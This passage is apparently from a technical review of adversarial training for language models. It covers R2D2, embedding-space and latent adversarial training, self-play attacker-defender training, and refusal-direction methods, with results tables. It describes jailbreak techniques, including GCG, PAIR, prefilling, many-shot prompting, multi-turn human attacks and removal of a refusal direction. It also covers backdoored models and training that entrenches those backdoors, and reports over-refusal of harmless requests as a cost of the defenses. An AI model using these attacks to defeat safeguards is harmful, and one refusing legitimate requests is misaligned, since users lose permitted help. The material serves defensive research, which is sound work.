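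Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training hadn't removed. The contractors' later examples tended to imply an injury instead of describing it, which seemed encouraging. But members of the research team, using different tactics, found more blatant failures.

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never let an injury through, and that Redwood's announcement had been too positive. With about 40 minutes' work, a colleague had produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had also failed to learn from its adversarial examples.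 At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it rated more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although most of them contained injuries.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to change it. But he didn't consider the project a clear negative result, because the small model, the borderline examples and the infrequent retraining could all explain the failures.

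### Searching over text and over embeddings

Human attackers are slow, so later work automated the search. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of harmful requests and attacks for testing language models, introduced a training method called R2D2. Its attacker is GCG, an automated search for triggers of the kind described earlier. One search takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them as the model changes:

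1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of the search on each, against the current model.
2. Train the model to refuse these prompts, and include ordinary conversations to keep it useful.
3. Every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The loss on each attacked prompt has the same two terms as in refusal training, one that makes a fixed refusal $y^+$ more likely and one that makes the harmful reply $y^-$ less likely. Unlike in refusal training, the prompt comes from a search against the model in its current state. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. A fresh 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 prompts drawn from the pool would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

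GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 also improved against every other attack in the comparison, but less so against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in readable prose. *HarmBench* concludes that training may need several different attacks to give general protection. R2D2's failure on past-tense requests, described earlier, also suggests this.

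A much cheaper search doesn't produce text at all. It changes the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens inside the model, called embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. They follow the slope for ten steps to find the changes that make the harmful reply most likely:

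$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta).$$

They then train the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta^*) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta^*)\big] + L_{\text{chat}}(\theta).$$

The term $L_{\text{chat}}$ is the loss on ordinary conversations. The middle term could decrease without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, so the method, called CAT, limits how much each of the first two terms can contribute. A variant called CAPO uses a preference loss, which keeps the model close to its original behavior without needing ordinary conversations.

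For each adversarial prompt, R2D2's search takes 2,565 forward passes through the model, while the embedding search takes ten forward and ten backward passes. One training update took 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO and 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2.

It isn't obvious that this would help against real attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. As with randomized smoothing, swapping one word for another can easily exceed this limit, so the allowed set probably contains almost no real prompts besides the original. It also excludes any prompt with added text. Robustness over this set implies nothing about rewritten requests, so a text attack is a new kind of attack for a model trained this way.

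Much of the protection carried over. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr-7B after CAT training, compared with 40% for the R2D2 model, which shares Zephyr's base model. But PAIR still succeeded often against two other CAT-trained models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, on all 40 test requests. With so few requests, the true success rate of an attack could still be as high as about 7%.

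In the most informative experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma, with the CAPO loss but without searching for worst-case perturbations of the embeddings, and its robustness did not improve. The gain therefore came from training on the worst case around each request. A single-step search improved robustness about as much as a ten-step one but left the model slightly less useful. With image classifiers, by contrast, single-step training sometimes gave almost no protection.

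They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Theory offers a partial explanation for the transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes simplified transformers and derives a bound on their loss under attacks on the original input. The bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. For training on text, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that training on added strings of one length protects against strings that are quadratically longer. That result covers a stronger search of the same kind, but not requests in readable prose.

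Most of the training requests in both searches were blunt commands, which turned out to be a weakness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer a dangerous request phrased as a polite question. Their own models also treated commands and polite questions differently, though they refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2 did. A search limited to prompts near a set of commands can miss failures on polite questions.

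### Covering more prompts

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial training fails on new prompts mainly because it covers too few requests. The average that matters, $R(\theta)$, is the worst-case loss around each prompt, averaged over all harmful exchanges that could occur in natural language, but training uses only a small, fixed set of requests. Better search lowers the maximum loss around each of these requests but doesn't help with a translated or past-tense version that lies far from all of them. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that searches aimed at fixed harmful replies cover too narrow a range of behavior.

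Hu and colleagues' remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates many more starting prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. It can therefore propose prompts that would plausibly lead to a given reply, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and predicts a reply from a prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then ran embedding-space adversarial training around all 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's replies in ordinary conversations.

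They tested the results on 100 other harmful requests. The columns below include Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, and Inpainting, which takes its prompts from a diffusion model. MixAT is a method from *MixAT* (2025) that combines text attacks with embedding perturbations during training. These are attack success rates for Llama3-8B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, resampled | Inpainting | Any of the five |
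|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding search on original requests (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Text and embedding search (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with embedding search (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Wider coverage and worst-case search fixed different failures. Training on diffusion prompts without a search cut the Inpainting attack's success rate from 98% to 23% but barely affected Best-of-N, even though Best-of-N relies on random variation. Searching around the original requests eliminated successful Best-of-N attacks but left Inpainting at 88%. Only DAT kept both success rates low. It complied with prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, as often as CAT did (46.4%, versus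 66.0% for the original model).

However, the large improvement is on an attack that DAT had in effect trained on, because the Inpainting test's prompts were generated with the same sampling method as the training prompts. Against the other four attacks, DAT and CAT performed about equally well on Llama3-8B, with differences of at most five requests in 100. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with past-tense and translated requests, but the main comparison doesn't include either.

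The results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, are better evidence of transfer. Compared with CAT, DAT lowered the success rate of PAIR from 14% to 0%, Best-of-N from 11% to 2%, and Inpainting from 92% to 14%. Part of the improvement could come from greater caution, since compliance on XSTest also fell from 54.4% to 46.4%.

Inpainting's success rate on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22% as the number of diffusion prompts per behavior used in training rose from one to 16. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than the number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts and another on the 16 least effective, then adjusted the two so that they complied equally often. The first model resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behavior produced a model that resisted 46%, more than the one trained on 16 ineffective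 prompts.

So the benefit comes more from finding prompts that work than from covering natural language evenly. Picking the best 16 of 1,000 prompts is a worst-case search, although it runs only once, before training.

The selection also undercuts the theorem that Hu and colleagues offer in support of DAT. They prove that replacing real prompts with the diffusion model's prompts changes $R(\theta)$ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$ anyway, so the theorem is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. Keeping 1.6% of the samples creates a distance of about 0.98 even if the diffusion model is perfect, so the evidence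 for the method is its test results rather than the theorem.

### Training the attacker as well

DAT fixes its starting prompts before training begins, so they don't change as the model improves. Another line of work uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks while a second model, the defender, learns to resist them. The attacker rewrites plain requests, some harmful and some harmless, and earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful one or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

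Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both roles. Their theory treats training as a game. If $\rho$ is the attacker, $\pi$ the defender and $r$ a score that is negative for unsafe replies, the game is

$$\min_\rho \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

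They prove that the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. The argument is short:

1. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get an average of at least zero.
2. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below zero.
3. At equilibrium, then, no such prompt exists.

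This turns an average over prompts into a worst-case guarantee only if the attacker can find every prompt. In real training, the attacker tries a tiny share of them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. The guarantee also relies on the scoring model to decide which responses are safe.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, and proves a stronger result that covers every reply the defender might sample. But its definition of equilibrium requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Since the defender can always refuse safely, this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion that its replies are safe.

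Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use separate models, but train them at the same time instead of alternating between them. They don't give the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then win by provoking gibberish. They have a judge compare pairs of replies, which they found more reliable than scoring replies one at a time.

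All three groups tested attacks they hadn't used in training. The table gives success rates against Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. TAP is another attack in which a language model rewrites the request, and X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Attack | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
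| TAP | not tested | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| GCG | not tested | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% → 33.6% | 47.8% → 24.4% | not tested |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% → 80.0% | 94.9% → 85.4% | not tested |

The groups used different judges and settings, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within each column, every attack succeeded less often, so the training did generalize to new attacks. It generalized least to attacks spread over several turns, which still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable text, and their model improved less against GCG's nonsense strings than against PAIR and TAP. R2D2 showed the reverse pattern. But Wen and colleagues' attacker also rewrote requests in natural language, and their defender improved most against GCG. So an attack's similarity to the training attacks only roughly predicts whether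 a model will resist it.

Paulus and colleagues' model also gave harmful answers to 4.7% of a fixed set of attack prompts that other researchers had computed on other models. Attacks run directly on it succeeded much more often, as the table shows. Attacks adapted to a defense usually succeed more often than the fixed attacks in the paper that introduced the defense. The success rates in these tables are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve, and a small gap between two defenses is weak evidence about which is safer.

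It is less certain whether continuing to train the attacker helps. Using Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared self-play, which keeps training the attacker, with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Harmful answers to disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the collection of user-invented tricks described earlier, fell to 27.2% with self-play and 51.4% with fixed attacks. The gap narrowed when they added ordinary chat data to preserve the model's conversational ability, with rates of 37.2% and 50.5%. An attacker trained against a frozen defender ended up using one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

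Paulus and colleagues found a similar benefit. Freezing their attacker raised harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. But Wen and colleagues got the opposite result, with 12.7% for a frozen attacker and 19.8% for one that kept learning. The defender trained against their frozen attacker also mistakenly refused more often, complying with 81.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% after full co-training. These comparisons all used fixed test prompts, so they don't establish how much a learning attacker adds against new attacks.

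WildJailbreak is also an easier test for these methods because all three groups took their plain training requests from it. Paulus and colleagues' version of Llama3.1-8B improved from 58.6% to 6.4% on WildJailbreak, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. The model also complied with 69.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

*CHASE* (2026) isolates the effect of varied attacks more cleanly. It trains two defenders the same way, one on attacks discovered by a reinforcement-learning attacker and the other on prompts collected from PAIR. Attack success fell by an average of 43.2% for the defender trained on discovered attacks and 28.6% for the one trained on PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender did well against PAIR but poorly against attacks that work differently. A learning attacker is only useful if it is strong enough, however. *Learning to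 Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains its attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

Training on varied attacks may matter less for other kinds of defense. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads. After training on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings together. In both cases, it refused about 10% of harmless requests in an over-refusal test. If that result holds against attacks adapted to the defense, a model may already represent harmful intent well enough that changing its internal processing can protect against many kinds of jailbreak at once.

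## Does a worst case in the hidden layers cover attacks nobody searched for?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for worst-case changes to a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and trains the model to behave well despite them. This protects against many, but far from all, attacks that developers never used in training. In one test, six automated attacks together broke a LAT-trained model on 10% of harmful requests, while people chatting with it succeeded on 75%. In the most direct comparison, training against worst-case changes worked better than training against random changes of the same size, clearly for images and less clearly for text.

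### Searching inside the network

Split a network into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes $x$. LAT leaves $x$ alone and adds a change $\delta$ to the activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

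One training step works as follows:

1. Run the input through $f$ and record the activations.
2. Follow the slope of the loss to find a harmful $\delta$, shortening it whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$.
3. Keep $\delta$ in place and update the parameters so that the model still gives the right output $y_i$.

If $f$ only looks up the embedding of each token, this is the embedding-space training described earlier.

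The objective above is untargeted, since the search only tries to make the right output less likely. A targeted search instead looks for the change that makes a particular bad output $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

The model then trains on the right output with $\delta_i^*$ in place. For a harmful request, an untargeted search may find a change that only produces gibberish, because gibberish also counts as not refusing. A targeted search has to find a change that produces the harmful answer.

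The argument for LAT is that a failure may be hard to trigger from the input but easy to trigger by changing the model's hidden activations. Suppose someone poisons a language model's training data to plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences to try, and a nearly correct one may have no effect. But the model might represent "trigger present" along a single direction in its activations, which a search could find by following the gradient. Training could then remove the behavior without anyone discovering the trigger.

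Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make this argument more generally in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Networks turn a vast space of inputs into more compact and abstract representations, so a search among the representations should have fewer possibilities to cover. Casper and colleagues don't assume that an attacker has access to the hidden layers. They change activations as a substitute for inputs that developers failed to think of.

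This gives no guarantee about real attacks, because a jailbreak can move the activations much further than $\epsilon$, and the search may miss the worst change even within that limit. Some training effort goes into failures that could never happen, since many activations within the limit do not correspond to any input. The objective also has a loophole, because a network could make a fixed-size change less harmful just by enlarging all its activations. Casper and colleagues also tried limits that scale with how much each neuron normally varies, which should close the loophole, but the results did not clearly differ.

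### Worst-case and random changes of the same size

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random latent perturbations, which randomly change the same activations with the same norm as LAT's. The random version is an average-case counterpart to LAT. They first planted trojans in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with each of the three methods. They repeated this for several perturbation sizes and saved many versions of each model along the way.

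They judged each method by its trade-off curve, which joins the versions that no other version beats on both ordinary performance and robustness. The table shows LAT's extra improvement in the area under this curve, relative to the improvement from adversarial training.

| Task | Test | Extra improvement from LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 18 attacks absent from training | 68% |
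| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Four trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Four trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Detecting injuries in text | Adversarial passages written by people | 1.1% |
| Detecting injuries in text | Eight trojans | 1.0% |

The 18 image attacks came from the benchmark of unforeseen attacks described earlier, without its two standard pixel attacks. The injury task used Redwood Research's data. For text, the adversarial training baseline perturbed embeddings, so no method trained on adversarial text.

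The 68% figures are ratios of two improvements, so they don't measure how many more images the network got right. A ratio like this can be large when the improvement in the denominator is small. That may be the case here, because most of the adversarially trained versions became less robust to the unseen attacks.

Random perturbations did worst relative to LAT on images, where every point on all three curves came from LAT. For any network trained with random perturbations, some LAT network did at least as well on both ordinary performance and robustness. On the injury task, LAT did better where the two measures were most evenly balanced, but not every point on the curve came from LAT. The gains of about 1% there are also hard to distinguish from the benefits of tuning. LAT requires a choice of layer, which the input-based method doesn't, and Casper and colleagues chose layers that gave both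 high ordinary performance and high robustness.

The image result is easier to understand from where they applied the changes. They perturbed the activations after the last block of a ResNet-50 network, when only an average and one linear layer remain. At the standard image size, this layer has $7 \times 7 \times 2{,}048 = 100{,}352$ numbers. Everything after it is linear up to the scores, so the gap between the right label's score and a wrong label's score changes by $a \cdot \delta$ for some fixed vector $a$. If $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$, the worst choice lowers the gap by $\epsilon\|a\|$. A random choice typically changes it by only

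$$\frac{\epsilon\|a\|}{\sqrt{100{,}352}} \approx \frac{\epsilon\|a\|}{317}.$$

This ignores a step that keeps activations within their usual range. LAT at this layer therefore trains the network to keep a wide margin between classes in its final features, while random changes of the same length require almost none. A wide margin helps against any attack, because fog, warping and pixel changes can alter the label only by moving these features across a boundary. But the objective does not limit how far a given amount of fog moves the features.

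By the same calculation, the comparison is less fair to average-case training, because random changes would have to be hundreds of times longer to affect the scores as much. Random changes of the same length as worst-case ones are therefore almost certain to teach the network little. Earlier work on noise training suggests that larger random changes would have helped more with random distortions, though perhaps not with deliberate attacks.

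Large random changes to a language model's activations can cause failures quite often. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested 100 harmful requests, adding random noise to one layer at a time before each new token. They compared this noise with changes chosen from a single gradient calculation.

| Model | Random changes, most vulnerable layer | Slope-based changes, most vulnerable layer | Random changes, success in at least one layer |
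|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% |

Gu and colleagues describe such shifts as minor, but they scale the noise to have the same mean and spread as the activations, so it is about as large as the signal it disturbs. In the last column, the attack also gets one try per layer, or 28 for the Qwen model. Still, choosing the direction deliberately only roughly doubled the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. With shifts this large, harmful behavior takes up a substantial share of the space around a refused request, so training on large random changes could plausibly reach it.

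They also fine-tuned models on successful perturbations of the models' most fragile layers. This didn't reduce the models' general abilities, and it made them more robust to other perturbations in the same benchmark, which were new cases of a familiar attack.

### When robustness training makes a model easier to attack

Casper and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training left most versions of their image network, from most training runs, less robust to the 18 unseen attacks than before. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose attacks they used, had found large improvements from the same general method. Both findings can be right, since some of Casper and colleagues' runs did improve robustness. Casper and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained network for only one pass through the data, which may be too little for it to develop the features that make adversarial training helpful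 elsewhere.

Their third task was text generation. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight trojans that each linked a keyword to a nonsense sentence. They then trained it on desirable examples alone, using each of the three methods, and measured how well it still predicted the undesirable text and the trojan sentences. With one dataset, LAT was better than adversarial training at making the model forget undesirable text. With the other, the desirable and undesirable texts were so similar that the methods' results hardly differed. For the trojans, LAT did better with one dataset and adversarial training with the other, although both datasets used the same trojans.

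Under some settings, all three methods entrenched the trojans, so the model predicted the nonsense sentences better than before. Random perturbations did this too, so the effect does not require a worst-case search. Further training on clean text may partly explain it. Hubinger and colleagues had already reported that adversarial training strengthened a backdoor in a language model, so removing visible failures can leave a hidden one in place or make it worse.

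None of these text-generation tests used a jailbreak. They measured what the model had forgotten, which is only indirect evidence about what an attacker could make it write.

### Training against a specific harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the targeted version against jailbreaks. For each harmful request $x$, they had a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ for the probability of reply $y$ when the change $\delta$ is in place. The search minimizes

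$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

The training loss swaps the two replies:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

An extra term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones. The search changes four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit, but only at the prompt's token positions.

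On Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared refusal training alone with refusal training plus embedding and latent attacks. Prefilling attacks supply the opening of the model's reply, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
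| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training eliminated harmful replies to plain requests but made PAIR more successful. Adding the internal attacks reduced every nonzero attack success rate, though none of the listed attacks had appeared in training. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

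The exact attack success rates depend on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes their automated judge reported were false alarms. With another judge, PAIR's success rate on the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, but the training methods ranked similarly.

The method needs far less compute than R2D2, which searches over text. On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while training with embedding and latent attacks took nine times as many. The gap in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as the other method. The model trained with embedding and latent attacks matched or beat the R2D2 model on all but one measure.

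It is less clear how much attacks on the hidden layers add to embedding attacks. On Llama-2-7B, training with embedding attacks alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and the many-shot rate from 20.8% to zero, so there was little left to improve. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't include a model trained this way.

A later comparison shows no sign of an advantage for deeper layers. Hu and colleagues tested a LAT version of Llama3-8B alongside the embedding-trained model discussed earlier. GCG attacks succeeded 9% of the time against the LAT model and 4% of the time against the embedding-trained one. For PAIR, the figures were 15% and 13%. Both models resisted every Best-of-N attack, but Inpainting, which uses prompts generated by a diffusion model, succeeded on 94% and 88% of requests. Although LAT's search did not depend on finding prompts, it did not protect the model against natural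 prompts outside its training data.

The best evidence that LAT can remove a failure nobody has found comes from backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared. They fine-tuned each model on general examples of harmless and harmful replies, without the keyword, using a preference loss with or without latent attacks. A separate reward model then scored the safety of the replies when the keyword was present. One model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. The other models also improved much more with latent attacks, and lost less than one point on MMLU.

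In one of the five models, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger. LAT worked well, but the researchers knew what kind of behavior the backdoor produced and aimed the search at it. In the experiments by Casper and colleagues, the search had no such target, and the trojans sometimes became more entrenched. Developers can use LAT without knowing the trigger, but it seems to work better when they know what the resulting failure looks like.

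Targeting also matters for jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an untargeted version was comparable to the targeted one or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. However, the untargeted version did less damage to general performance.

They also tested an attacker who can retrain the model. After using several methods to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, they repeatedly trained the models on only two examples of the removed material. This restored 74.7% of the lost test performance on average for models without LAT and 59.9% for models with it. Training against changes to activations therefore provides some protection against changes to parameters, but most of the lost performance still came back.

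### Human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat interface. The testers could send as many messages as they liked but could not see inside the model or write any of its replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request independently.

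The testers succeeded on 75.4% of 240 harmful requests. Six automated attacks, two of which had access to the model's parameters, together succeeded on 10.0%, and none exceeded 5.8% alone. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the testers' results, and an attack counted only if both judged the result harmful, so loose grading probably doesn't explain the difference.

The gap exists partly because people could try repeatedly, change tactics, and spread an attack over several messages. Across the four defenses that Li and colleagues tested, about 92% of successful human attacks took more than one message. LAT trains on single requests, so a harmful aim that emerges over several messages can produce activations far from any in its training data.

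Other defenses had the same weakness. Against RR, which disrupts the internal representations behind harmful replies, automated attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time and human attackers 51.7%. A low success rate for automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense is safe against a determined person, even when the defense wasn't designed around any particular attack.

LAT may still have slowed the attackers. A successful attack on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than on any of the other three defenses. But the testers did not attack an undefended Llama-3-8B under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much time LAT added. One tester found the LAT model only slightly harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it one of the most challenging models they had worked with. Testers also reported that it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially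 after it had refused a harmful one.

### What LAT changes inside the model

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one direction in the activations. We can estimate it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, an attacker with access to the model can remove it from every activation vector $h$:

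$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested whether LAT protects against this. They found that LAT made refusal more concentrated, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to remove. They measured how the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat differed between harmful and harmless requests. In the LAT model, the two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in one trained with embedding attacks.

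After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of 520 harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The difference between the LAT model and the original is small enough to be chance, but the embedding-trained model's advantage is not. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective at disabling refusals in all three models.

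The training may naturally concentrate the refusal signal. If the search can push activations only a limited distance, one way for the model to withstand it is to make the difference between "refuse" and "answer" large along a few directions. But this gives a clearer target to an attacker who can edit the model, which matters mostly for models whose parameters are public. The finding also comes from one older model and an untargeted form of LAT.

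Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, turned the same attack into a training method, ReFAT. They argue that jailbreaks share a mechanism, suppressing the refusal direction, and that removing this direction approximates the worst-case change. Training can therefore remove the direction instead of searching for a change to each request. ReFAT made three models substantially more robust with much less computation than earlier adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also makes LAT more efficient, in part by restricting which changes training can make to the model's parameters.

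Later tests of ReFAT do not support the claim that a model able to refuse without one particular direction would resist every jailbreak. That would follow if every jailbreak worked by suppressing that direction.

### Fewer attacks, more refusals

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of LAT on Llama3-8B. It tested attacks using two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and measured over-refusal on 130 harmless requests that look harmful. Adaptive Attack combines a handwritten template with a random search. LATPC is the paper's own method.

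| Training | PAIR, HarmBench | Adaptive Attack, HarmBench | Adaptive Attack, AdvBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.4% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Refusal training | 40.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% | 18.6% |
| Untargeted LAT | 39.0% | 85.5% | 77.0% | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3% | 12.9% | 67.0% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 88.1% | 65.0% | 29.2% |
| LATPC | 17.0% | 13.8% | 63.0% | 26.2% |

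Untargeted LAT was hardly better than refusal training against these attacks and refused twice as many harmless requests. Targeted LAT was much more robust on HarmBench, but Adaptive Attack succeeded against the same model on 67% of AdvBench requests. The attack was equally new to the model on both benchmarks, so even robustness to a single attack can depend heavily on which requests the attacker makes. ReFAT barely changed Adaptive Attack's success rate on HarmBench, which suggests this attack does more than suppress the one direction ReFAT removes.

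Yi and colleagues also looked at why models refuse harmless requests. Before adversarial training, the activations for borderline harmless requests were close to those for ordinary harmless ones. Afterward, they lay between the activations for harmless and harmful requests.

LATPC tries to correct this while the model is running. It first trains the model much as ReFAT does, but removes only the parts of the refusal direction that vary least from request to request. A simple classifier at each layer then estimates how likely a request is to belong to the borderline group. If the estimate is too high, LATPC moves the activations toward those of ordinary harmless requests, only as far as needed to bring the estimate close to zero.

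On Mistral-7B, this calibration reduced refusals of harmless requests from 83.1% to 45.0%, but Adaptive Attack's success rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. Some increase is understandable, because a well-disguised harmful request may look like a borderline harmless one. On Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 48.5% to 33.1%, and the attack never succeeded with or without calibration. On Llama3-8B, the attack's success rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising because calibration makes requests look more harmless to the model.

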